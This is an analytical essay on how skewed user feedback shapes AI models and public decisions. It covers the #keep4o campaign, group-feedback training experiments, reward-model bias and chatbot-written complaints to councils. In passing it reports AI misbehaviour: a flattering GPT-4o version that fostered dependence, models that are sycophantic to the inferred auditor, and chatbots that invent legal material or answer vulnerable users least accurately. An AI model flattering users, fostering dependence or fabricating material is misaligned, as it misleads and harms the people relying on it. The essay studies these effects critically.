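| An end to stigma against users and their attachments | 13% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
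| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |

A post could make more than one demand. Wu hasn't finished checking how the posts were sorted, and the checks so far cover only the reasons people gave, so the exact percentages may change. But none of the categories is a request to make the default warmer for everybody. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, but they mostly demanded their old model, an explanation or a choice.

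The campaign also produced its own research. In December 2025, *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) reported on 645 people recruited through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Duchesne and Xu disclose that they are active members of the campaign, and they wrote the report for OpenAI and two state justice departments. Of the GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% said the model was a significant or essential aid. Nearly all of those who had tried to replace it for this purpose said they had failed.

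A survey recruited this way can show that such users exist, but not how common they are. It also can't support the report's comparison of its results with the effects of antidepressants, because respondents rated their past wellbeing from memory and knew the survey was about GPT-4o's impact on their lives.

### The argument from intensity

Still, even a small group might deserve a large influence if it has a great deal to lose. Applied to GPT-4o, the argument runs roughly as follows:

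1. A company should consider how much a decision affects each person, as well as how many people it affects.
2. Some users had far more at stake in GPT-4o than others did.
3. The protest showed who those users were.
4. OpenAI was therefore right to give them more influence than their numbers alone would justify.

The claim that stakes matter is hard to reject entirely, because if OpenAI only counted the users on each side, a trivial convenience for millions would outweigh a serious loss for thousands. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that a rule rewarding strong feelings may favor whoever has the most extreme ones, but a company could reduce that risk by limiting how much weight it gives any one person.

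Some users plausibly also had much more to lose, such as the disabled respondents in the campaign's survey, though nobody knows how many others are like them. But strongly wanting to keep something doesn't prove that keeping it is good for you. OpenAI had already withdrawn one flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, as Wu notes. If attachment gives users more influence, a model that makes people dependent on it also gives them a reason to defend it. Naito makes the related point that attachment makes later safety changes commercially and politically difficult.

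People who depend on a model suffer when a company takes it away, whether or not they should have come to rely on it. Their suffering is a good reason to give long notice and make the transition gradual, but a weaker reason to keep the model forever.

The most doubtful part of the argument is the inference from how much users protest to how much they have at stake. Someone who posts 79 times in nine days may care intensely, or may just have free time. A user who depends on GPT-4o to get through a difficult job might have no time to post. Income also affects who can protest by cancelling. Two people may be equally attached to the model, but if a month's subscription costs one an hour's pay and the other a day's, only the first is likely to have a subscription to cancel.

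Among subscribers with similar incomes, cancelling is better evidence of how much someone cares than complaining is, because people don't give up a useful service on a whim. But free users have no subscription to cancel, however much they care. OpenAI may have had a good commercial reason to charge for access to an older model that costs money to run, but it doesn't follow that paying users should have more influence over how the next model talks to everyone.

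A company could measure more fairly how strongly users want the old model by asking a random sample of them, free and paying, to choose between it and something else they value, such as higher usage limits. The company would have to adjust for heavy users valuing the limits more, but nobody would need free time or a subscription to be heard.

Even perfect information about how strongly users feel would support some responses better than others. Suppose ten of 1,000 users would each lose 50 points of satisfaction without GPT-4o. Keeping it as an option would lower the satisfaction of each of the other 990 by a fifth of a point, perhaps because it slows work on newer models. The ten would avoid a total loss of 500 points and the rest would lose a total of 198, so the option is worth keeping.

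A warmer default is different. Suppose it gives the ten only 10 points each, or 100 in total, because it only partly replaces what they lost. If the other 990 dislike the new manner by a fifth of a point each, the net loss is 98. If they like it by the same amount, the net gain is 298. The result depends on the mild preferences of people who said nothing, and the protest provides very little information about those. People who slightly preferred a cooler chatbot also had little reason to organise, as Olson's theory of small groups would predict.

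OpenAI could have given the ten a preset and left the default unchanged. It may have had evidence that most people wanted more warmth, in which case the change was an ordinary response to users. Neither announcement includes the views of users outside the protest.

### Why the second protest failed

By Wu's count, posts with the hashtag peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Circumstances had changed since August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model without warning and upset both people who were attached to it and people who needed time to adapt their work. By February, the second group had had six months to adapt, and OpenAI had given everyone about two weeks' notice. The number of committed users had probably also fallen, in which case their cancellations would have cost the company less.

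OpenAI's stated reasons were that the improvements to newer models were in place and that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. This was consistent with Altman's promise in August to be guided by usage. But usage is also a form of feedback, and only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so free users who missed it counted as people who had not chosen it.

The most attached users found it hard to leave, and many of them felt that no other model could replace GPT-4o. Some tried to recreate it through the API, which lets outside software use OpenAI's models. On 17 February, according to Wu, the company removed the API version that was kept in line with the one in ChatGPT, although an older fixed version remained.

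The protest therefore delayed the retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. Its influence on ChatGPT's manner lasted longer, if OpenAI's own account is right. The company had in effect treated demand for one model as evidence that users wanted warmth, and then made ChatGPT warmer for everyone.

The campaign doesn't fit the definition of capture very well, because the most vocal users ended up without the model they had asked for. Any lasting benefit went to people who like a warmer chatbot, whether or not they protested, and any harm fell on people who dislike one. The campaign was deliberate, but there is little sign that its members meant to change how ChatGPT talks to other people.

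## Experiments that train one model on different groups' feedback

OpenAI changed many things between withdrawing GPT-4o and making ChatGPT warmer, so outsiders can't tell how much the protesters contributed. Researchers can isolate the effect of a group's feedback by training copies of one model in the same way, on the same kind of question, and varying only whose feedback each copy learns from. These models don't govern anyone, but the experiments directly test whether a skewed set of contributors produces a skewed model.

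Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, used ratings from paid participants. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, used simulated Democrats and Republicans. Both teams relied mainly on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a training method that does without a separate reward model. Read backwards, the formula for the policy that optimisation settles on gives the score that a model's behaviour implies for answer $a$:

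$$r(a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \text{constant}$$

DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until its behaviour predicts which answers people picked. It still pools all the comparisons, so a group that contributes more of them has more influence on the model, just as it would with a reward model.

### Paid raters in two countries

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half of them in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to play a character, such as someone who believes in patriarchy.

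The researchers then fine-tuned copies of seven small models on the ratings of one group at a time, with the same number of ratings from each side of a comparison. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the results. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than copies trained on men's. The grader judged 4.9% more answers emotionally aware, in percentage points, when the feedback came from liberals instead of conservatives, and 4.6 points more when it came from White instead of Black raters. (The paper's introduction gives the three effects as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points, which differs slightly from its results section.)

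The effects were consistent across the seven models, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same few hundred people, so this consistency is weak evidence that another sample of raters would produce the same result. Only 138 participants were Black, and at five answers each they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Each participant also saw a random selection of answers, so the groups rated partly different answers. Training two copies of a model on ratings from two random halves of the White participants would have shown how large a difference chance alone can produce, but the paper doesn't report this test.

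The direction of two of the effects is puzzling. Conservative and Black participants found the original answers more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet models trained on their ratings were graded less emotionally aware. Ratings from people who already find most answers considerate may change a model less. Or the grades, which came from GPT-4o-mini, may be closer to how liberal and White raters judge emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues checked these grades against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they didn't ask each group to judge the model trained on its own feedback. Their results are therefore evidence that the source of feedback changes a model, but not that the change benefits the people who supplied the feedback, which capture also requires.

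### How far apart the raters were

The paper's abstract makes the raters' disagreements look larger than they were. It says that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, that conservatives rated them 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on it than White participants did. In the published paper's main text, the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness is 27%, and 27.9% is their figure for sensitivity.

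That slip hardly matters, but the percentages are easy to misread because they come from odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.27 means the *odds* of a higher rating are 27% greater. If half of liberals' ratings called an answer emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives' would. The "44% higher" for Black participants would likewise mean 59% against 50%. The 18% lower figure for men would mean that if half of women's ratings called an answer toxic, about 45% of men's would.

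Members of the same group often disagreed too. Their agreement about toxicity scored between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel of only women would therefore contain much of the disagreement found in a mixed one, which limits how far a model can shift when one sex supplies all the feedback.

### Design choices that outweighed the choice of raters

Ali and colleagues also tested different ways of using ratings from the same raters. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

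| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Five-point scale, average for each answer | 0.229 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | 0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rater per answer | 0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

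Moving from a five-point rating scale to a two-point one worsened the result by 0.044, and replacing individual ratings with a majority vote worsened it by 0.084. Both effects are larger than the 0.035 difference between women's and men's feedback. The training method had an even larger effect. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, which has the model write several answers and rewards the better ones, reduced it by 0.020. An engineer with no view about men and women could therefore change the model more through a technical setting than by replacing every male rater with a female one.

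Some of these gaps are due to the amount of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the unanimity rule left only about 260 of 1,761 for training. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as a majority vote. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does, and did almost as well as keeping every rating. The GRPO result could easily depend on the settings the researchers chose.

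Majority voting can also shrink a minority's influence without changing who takes part. Suppose one person in ten finds a certain kind of answer offensive, and three people rate each example. Offended raters will be the majority for only 2.8% of those answers. Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping disagreement makes training more inclusive as well as safer. They measured toxicity, not whose view prevailed, so the claim about inclusion is an inference, although the arithmetic supports it.

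Much of what the models learned seems to have been a general civility that most raters wanted. Training on ratings of emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity by about 0.146, and training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness nearly as much as training on awareness ratings did. The difference in toxicity between training on women's feedback and training on men's was only about a seventh of the reduction from training on everybody's ratings. A harder test would need questions on which the groups disagree.

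### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the 500 questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans in OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions with the answers broken down by party. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each giving one of the survey's options. Simulated Democrats preferred an answer with the option most popular among Democrats and rejected one with the least popular, and simulated Republicans did the same for their party. One copy received feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican.

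The researchers compared the copies on 160 divisive questions that neither had seen in training. Averaged over five runs, the copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), 20.6% for GPT-OSS (20 billion) and 12.1% for Mistral (7 billion). In all five runs for each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, this would happen about once in 32 attempts for any one model.

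The direction of the differences between copies is better evidence than the percentages, because randomness in training can make two copies differ even if they learn from the same people. The main experiment trained no pair of copies on identical audiences, so it did not measure how often this happens.

The copies differed much less when training was weaker, even though the simulated users and their opinions were the same. When the researchers went through the data once instead of twice, at a third of the learning rate, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. A company could therefore collect badly skewed feedback and see little effect in one update, then a large effect after training harder on the same data.

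The simulated users were also more predictable than real partisans, because each one always sided with their party's majority. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans prefer option A to option B. A real audience that was 90% Democratic would favour A in 58% of comparisons, and one that was 90% Republican would favour it in 42%. In the experiment, the figures would be 90% and 10%, and the Bradley–Terry gap between the options would be nearly seven times as large. The simplification can also hide differences between the parties. If most Democrats and most Republicans prefer A, the simulated audiences agree completely, even if A is much more popular in one party. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted a strong signal and that a version with varied opinions inside each party still needs testing.

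Multiple-choice questions may also be an imperfect measure of a model's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that fixed questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the person it takes to be asking. Both copies answered the same questionnaire, so this adaptation can't by itself explain why they differed. But they might not differ as much in ordinary conversation, where users reveal more about themselves.

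### Issues that nobody gave feedback on

Feedback on one subject sometimes changed answers on another. Törnberg and colleagues divided the questions into four areas: foreign policy; government, democracy and media; economics and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration. They removed one area from training and tested the copies on that area alone. The Qwen copies still differed on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with a different prompt format, and the differences were in the expected political direction in every run.

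The other models were less consistent. Mistral's copies showed a stable political difference mainly on economics and welfare, while the direction of GPT-OSS's difference varied with the subject and the prompt. The tests were also small, with only eight usable questions on foreign policy and at most 48 in any area.

If the effect is real, a group could influence decisions it has never commented on. A landlord might collect feedback on repair hours and find that the system had also changed how it treats rent arrears. This seems most likely where certain opinions tend to go together, as in American party politics, because a model whose original training included many partisan opinions can predict the others from a few. Tenants' opinions about repair hours and arrears may not be connected in this way. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, group differences in one quality did not measurably carry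 over to the other, though the experiments could have missed small effects.

### A loop between choosing a model and shaping it

People who dislike a chatbot's politics can use another one. If each company trains on feedback from its own users, a chatbot that leans slightly left will attract more left-leaning users, learn from them, and lean further. Törnberg and colleagues call this the *centrifugal alignment spiral*. The evidence for its parts varies a good deal:

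| Part of the loop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Political identity affects which chatbot people choose | An experiment with 1,884 Americans |
| Feedback from a partisan audience shifts a model | Real training with simulated users |
| People choose according to the shifts that such training produces | None yet |
| Repeated rounds drive models apart | Computer simulation |

In the experiment with people, reported separately by members of the same team, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This held even when participants were paid for accurate answers, and 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred.

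The simulation puts 5,000 users and four models on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Users tend to choose models near their own position. A model at $z$ then moves according to

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar f - z_t) - \lambda z_t$$

where $\bar f$ is the average position in its users' feedback, $\eta$ is how readily the model learns, and $\lambda$ is a pull back towards neutral. In the standard settings, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.01.

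A short calculation shows when the models separate. Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4. If $\alpha$ is how strongly political fit affects people's choices, a model slightly off centre at $z$ attracts an audience whose average position is about $0.4\alpha z$. The model keeps moving outwards if learning outweighs the pull back, which happens when

$$\alpha > \frac{1 + \lambda/\eta}{0.4}$$

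With the standard settings the tipping point is 3. A stronger pull towards neutral, with $\lambda$ at 0.05, raises it to 5.

The main simulations set $\alpha$ at 4, so small initial differences between the models grow. But the experiment with people fits values from about 1 to 4, depending on how large a political difference they perceived between the chatbots, which nobody measured. With $\alpha$ at 2, the differences between models in this simplified version would shrink. Habit makes separation easier, because users who return to the same model keep its audience distinct. Törnberg and colleagues also find plausible cases in which models separate and others in which they don't, and say that fragmentation is not inevitable.

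Shuffling the feedback in the simulation, so that users chose models as before but their reactions went to random models, removed most of the separation. The models therefore have to learn from their own users, as well as have partisan audiences, to separate this much.

### Pooling feedback across audiences

An obvious way to break the loop is to train every model on everybody's feedback. Törnberg and colleagues tried this on a very small, half-billion-parameter version of Qwen by replacing part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The middle column of the table, which follows from the mixing proportions, shows how far apart the two audiences remained in their share of Democrats.

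| Share of feedback pooled | Remaining gap between audiences | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| All | 0 points | 3.8% |

The last row partly provides the missing control. With full pooling, the two copies learned from separate random draws of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% divergence is presumably noise. The political gap between their answers fell from 0.057 to 0.009 but did not vanish. For the larger Qwen and Mistral models, which were trained more lightly, the gap works out to about 0.011 or 0.012, barely above 0.009. This comparison is loose because the models and methods differ, but the 3–4% divergence under light training may contain little political effect.

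The 90/10 contrast is deliberately extreme, but the table also includes a smaller one that can be compared with the experiment with people. In that experiment, Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by up to 19.9 percentage points. If two equally popular chatbots divided an evenly split public that way, their audiences would be about 60/40 and 40/60, a gap of 20 points. In the table's row for that gap, 10.0% of answers differed, about six points above the apparent noise. Each row comes from a single run on one tiny model, so this result only hints at the size of the effect.

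Pooling feedback makes models resemble one another, but the pool can still be unrepresentative. Suppose two chatbots have 100,000 users each, and 3% of the first chatbot's users rate its answers but only 1% of the second's do. The combined feedback contains 3,000 ratings from the first audience and 1,000 from the second. If both chatbots are trained on it, they will agree with each other, but both will favour the first audience. A company that monitored only divergence between the models would miss this bias. Törnberg and colleagues point out more broadly that pooling leaves open whose preferences should define the common target, and they warn against leaving this to whichever users provide the most feedback.

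A model trained on pooled feedback may also learn to answer each group differently. In an exploratory test, the researchers trained models on a balanced mix of feedback in which every example named the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of the test questions, compared with 3–4% for Qwen. Copies of Mistral trained on different groups' feedback had diverged least, and copies of Qwen most, so some models may respond to disagreement by tailoring their answers to the user instead of shifting overall. This evidence is only suggestive because the test had one run per model.

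### Whose opinions reward models already favour

Outsiders rarely know who supplied the feedback behind a deployed model, but they can check published reward models for signs that they favor some groups' views. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared those with the answers 60 demographic groups gave.

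The reward models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). They most closely matched people from the American South who had less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group rarely improved the match with that group and often worsened it, so an operator probably can't correct a tilt toward some groups just by adding an instruction.

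These results don't show who gave the feedback, because Elle compared finished reward models and did not train any. A reward model that closely matches a group's preferences also won't necessarily produce a chatbot that favours that group. Suppose a reward model scores answer A 0.2 higher than answer B, which converts to a 55% preference for A. In one group 45% of people prefer A, and in another 90% do. The model's 55% is much closer to the first group's figure, although most of that group prefers B. If a developer then trains a chatbot to strongly optimise these scores, with $\beta$ at 0.1, it will choose A 88% of the time, close to the second group's 90%.

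Elle argues that the consistent order of the groups matters because training depends on relative scores. That doesn't follow, because two reward models can rank the groups identically and still prefer different answers, as the example shows. Small score differences also produce percentages near an even split, which tend to match groups whose opinions are evenly spread, whoever the raters were. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the ranking may not hold for current reward models.

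### From small models to production systems

Nobody can scale these percentages up to a commercial chatbot, because some differences between the experiments and production could weaken a group's influence and others could strengthen it. The largest model in the experiments had 20 billion parameters, and both teams trained small add-on components instead of the whole model. Companies also combine human feedback with other signals, which can dilute a group's influence. But they may train harder and for many more rounds. Törnberg and colleagues found that divergence rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 32.9% with 50, even though the additional users held the same opinions.

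Neither experiment includes people who stay silent. Prolific participants are paid to give ratings, and simulated users respond whenever the answers differ enough to rank. The researchers set each group's share of the feedback by hand, whereas in a real channel it depends on how often each group responds. An evenly divided public would produce 60/40 feedback if one side responded one and a half times as often as the other, and 90/10 if it responded nine times as often. A ninefold gap is extreme, but the threefold gap in New Yorkers' reports about trees would produce 75/25.

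Both teams also compared opposing groups with each other, but neither compared a model trained on skewed feedback with one trained on representative feedback. A company with a feedback log could do that by training one copy of its model on the logged ratings and another on ratings from a random sample of users whom it had persuaded to answer. It would then ask people who had never rated a response to compare the two copies without knowing which was which. If they consistently preferred the second copy, the company would have a direct measure of how much worse the model served them because their ratings were missing.

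## Public consultations and complaints in the age of AI

A public consultation is open to anyone, so each group's share of the responses depends on how many of its members hear about it, have time to respond and think it worth the trouble. People now use chatbots to write to public bodies, and officials use language models to sort what they receive. This puts a model between the public and those in power, as a governing AI would. Unlike a governing AI, though, the model isn't retrained on the responses, and officials still make the decisions.

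### Who comments on American financial rules

US federal agencies have to invite comments on their draft rules and consider the substantive ones before issuing a final version. The working paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) draws on 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation. The comments cover 239 rulemakings at seven agencies up to 2018. The researchers matched about a fifth of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up, and compared these organisations with similar ones that had not commented.

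They left out individuals, who mostly send form letters as part of a campaign that some organisation runs. The study therefore measures inequality among organisations, which turns out to be large:

| Type of organisation | Average assets if it commented | Average assets if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | $98 million | $9 million |
| Credit unions | $675 million | $183 million |
| Industry associations | $9 million | $2 million |

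Response rates varied even more. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. Much of that gap must reflect what each had at stake, since an animal shelter has little reason to comment on derivatives rules. But among banks with about $1 billion in assets, the estimated chance of commenting was 29% for a commercial bank and 12% for a non-profit savings association.

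Unequal turnout misleads officials only if the organisations that participate less want something different, and in this case some did. Dodd-Frank limited debit card fees but exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks feared that the limit would become the market norm anyway, so their association asked the Federal Reserve to require separate rates for exempt banks. Fed officials met individually with several large banks but no small ones, and did not adopt the request. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one possible reason the request failed is that large banks dominated the lobbying.

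Influence across all the rules was measured by counting the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Comments from richer companies scored higher, while the pattern for non-profits was less clear. Non-profits with more volunteers were no more successful than others, so the link between wealth and influence doesn't seem to arise because richer organisations represent more people.

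The measure is rough because it includes the preamble, where an agency discusses the comments it has received, so an argument that the agency quoted and then rejected could still score well. Carpenter and colleagues read the highest-scoring comments and found that the agencies had engaged with them seriously and often changed the rule. This supports the measure for those comments but is weaker evidence about the thousands with middling scores. Steven Rashin, a co-author, had earlier found no link between commenters' resources and their success in comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), one of the seven agencies.

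### How the Consult tool sorts responses

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its in-house AI team built a tool called Consult to help officials analyse the responses. For each question, Consult looks for common themes across all the responses and condenses them into a shorter list, which officials edit. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials see how often each theme appeared.

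Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe the tool's first live trial, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had assigned to every response and corrected them where necessary. The evaluation scores the match with a standard measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1/P + 1/R}$$

$P$ is the share of Consult's themes that the official accepted, and $R$ is the share of the official's themes that Consult had found. If Consult found only theme A in a response but the official thinks it raises A and C, then $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. The average score was 0.76, and officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier trial, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and agreed completely 62% of the time.

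On those figures, Consult agrees with a human reviewer nearly as well as a second human would. However, the officials in the Scottish trial saw Consult's choices already ticked, so agreeing took no effort. They might have agreed with Consult less often if they had started from a blank list.

Makinson and colleagues argue that small errors matter little because policy depends mainly on how the themes rank, and the corrections had a "negligible impact" on the rankings. This seems a little generous. In their example question, Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, but after the officials' corrections, B led by 329 to 250. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. A minister who wants a rough idea of the main concerns could accept such errors, but people whose concern changed rank might not.

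### Views that the themes leave out

An unusual view can disappear when no theme fits it. Consult could label such a response "Other", but did so only 47 times, while the officials used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which means they saw a reason where Consult had found none.

Some of these corrections were the officials' own mistakes, and sometimes they used "Other" just to mark a negative response. They later concluded that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list, so the tool had apparently identified those concerns and they were lost when the list was shortened. Human editing can also add themes. Consult had put all legally protected characteristics into one theme, and the officials gave each characteristic its own.

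The evaluation doesn't break down accuracy by group of people or writing style, so the average could hide a large gap. If nine tenths of responses are in fluent prose and score 0.79, the remaining tenth could score 0.49 and the average would still be 0.76. The team could test for this by rewriting a few hundred responses, some in formal English and some as hurried text messages, without changing the point. If the themes changed with the wording, people who write informally would be losing influence even when they took part.

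Officials will also check less. Consult has since sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. At the Scottish trial's median of 23 seconds each, one person would need about 320 hours to check that many. In a press release about the Scottish trial, the UK government said that officials would soon no longer read every response to major consultations, though they would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted responses into them. Officials can spot a strange theme on a dashboard fairly easily, but somebody has to read the responses to find a view that never became a theme. Reading even a few hundred randomly chosen responses in full would help.

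### What a theme count rewards

Even a perfectly accurate count measures how often people raised a theme, which is different from how many people care about it. If $N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, $\rho_g$ their response rate, $k_g$ the number of responses each respondent sends and $m_{gt}$ the share of those responses that mention theme $t$, the count is

$$C_t = \sum_g N_g\,\rho_g\,k_g\,m_{gt}$$

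A group can make its themes more prominent by having more members respond, by sending more responses each, or by mentioning more things in each response. With chatbots, the last two take almost no effort.

Imagine that 200 tenants tell their landlord what next year's budget should cover. Of these, 120 each send one sentence about damp. The other 80 care about parking, and the chatbots that draft their replies add paragraphs about lighting and bin storage. Damp still comes first, with 120 mentions against 80 for each of the others. But a second draft costs nothing, so the 80 might each persuade a partner to send one too:

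| Theme | One response per household | Two from each chatbot household | Two, with each response's weight split among its themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Parking | 80 | 160 | 53 |
| Lighting | 80 | 160 | 53 |
| Bin storage | 80 | 160 | 53 |

Damp falls from first to last among the themes, although every response comes from a real tenant. Splitting each response's weight among its themes puts damp back on top, but it also penalises a tenant who really has three serious problems. Makinson and colleagues averaged their accuracy score over responses so that long ones with many themes would not dominate, but they describe no such safeguard for the theme counts.

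If the ranking of themes drives the recommendations, as the evaluation says it does, the number of people who make a point matters, even if officials don't consider the consultation a vote. Officials should look for good points, however few people make them, and they can reply that they do.

### The rise in chatbot-written complaints

In November 2026, the Guardian reported that British public bodies were struggling with complaints written with chatbots, according to a summary in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). A caseworker for a Labour MP said that half of her office's emails now involve AI. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long. The longest she knew of was 200 pages. She said that chatbots tend to turn a complaint about bins into a legal claim, sometimes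 with case law from another country or invented material. In the same month, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reported a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport council in Wales.

It is harder to tell how much AI has increased the number of complaints. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, but that was only 5% more than its previous peak two years earlier. New employment tribunal claims from individuals rose by 28% in a year, but people sue their employers for many reasons. The most direct evidence is an analysis on the blog foimonkey of how people begin and end their messages on a website for information requests. About 94% used to keep the site's standard opening and sign-off. That fell to 86% in the first half of 2025, while sign-offs typical of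 chatbots became more common. This suggests that a fair number of people paste in text from a chatbot, though the analysis can't show whether they would otherwise have written their own requests or made none.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) collected 84 possible cases of AI-driven surges in 11 jurisdictions, and they think such surges are probably widespread. They distinguish an increase in the number of requests from an increase in the length or complexity of each one.

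Length alone can change who gets attention. If half of a council's complainants start sending 20 pages instead of two, every 100 complaints contain 1,100 pages instead of 200, and the people who still write two pages account for only 9% of the pages. Staff don't read every page equally carefully, but councils get no extra money when complaints rise, according to Evans. Time spent on a 20-page letter about a parking fine therefore leaves less for other work, possibly including a short note about a broken stairlift.

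### New voices or louder ones

A chatbot could help people who have never felt able to write a formal letter, but it could also let people who already complain do so more often and at greater length. A council can't tell which is happening from the total number of complaints. Say it used to get 100 complaints a month, 80 from confident residents and 20 from quieter ones, and now gets 130. The quieter residents' share rises from 20% to 38% if they made all 30 extra complaints, and falls to 15% if the confident residents did.

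Whether chatbots make feedback more or less equal depends on who uses them and how much they help each user. If 30% of confident residents and 10% of quieter ones use a chatbot, and it triples what each user sends, the quieter group's share of submissions falls from 20% to 16%. But a chatbot may help quieter residents more, because confident residents could already write a letter. If it triples a confident user's output and multiplies a quieter user's tenfold, the quieter group's share rises to 23%, even though fewer of them use it.

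JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) provides some evidence on who uses chatbots. It reports a UK survey of 3,287 people that the legal charity ran with university researchers. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had used a chatbot to discuss it. These users were more likely than others to be young, male and employed. Only 6% relied on AI alone. Most also had other help, if only from a search engine or a relative.

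On the other hand, chatbot users were less likely than others to have had help from a solicitor or barrister, and somewhat more likely to have gone to the charity Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. Many of their problems were about housing, debt or employment, which legal aid largely doesn't cover. So chatbots do seem to reach people who lack a lawyer. Some users asked for help drafting complaints and emails, while others wanted to know what a letter meant or what would happen in court.

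Neither hypothesis fits this very well, because young men with jobs are not the inarticulate, and they aren't obviously the people who dominated complaints before. Older and offline people are the most likely to lose out, since they gain nothing from easier drafting and have to wait in the same queue. The survey can't show how large this effect is, because it covered legal problems in general and didn't count what people sent to public bodies. A council could find out by recording how many of its complainants are new and asking a sample of them whether they would have written without AI.

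*Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) reports that the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos has said almost everyone who goes to court without a lawyer now uses AI. But JUSTICE found that only one in six people with a legal dispute had used a chatbot. If both are right, AI users are heavily over-represented among people who go to court without a lawyer.

A letter written by a chatbot may still not make the problem clear to the reader. Jim Moore, who advises employers, told the Guardian that AI-written letters from staff often leave out what the person wants. JUSTICE also points to evidence that friendly chatbots give their least accurate answers to people who sound most vulnerable.

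### Limits on complaints

The obvious response to a flood of complaints is to make complaining harder again. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* mentions word limits and fixed forms, for instance. A word limit mainly burdens people without a chatbot, because everyone else can ask theirs to shorten the complaint. A form may be better if it asks plainly what went wrong and what the person wants. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, Schmitz and colleagues recommend linking the most exposed services to digital identity, which would allow a limit on requests per person. That would stop one person from sending fifty complaints while still letting fifty people complain once each, but it would shut out anyone who can't get a digital identity.

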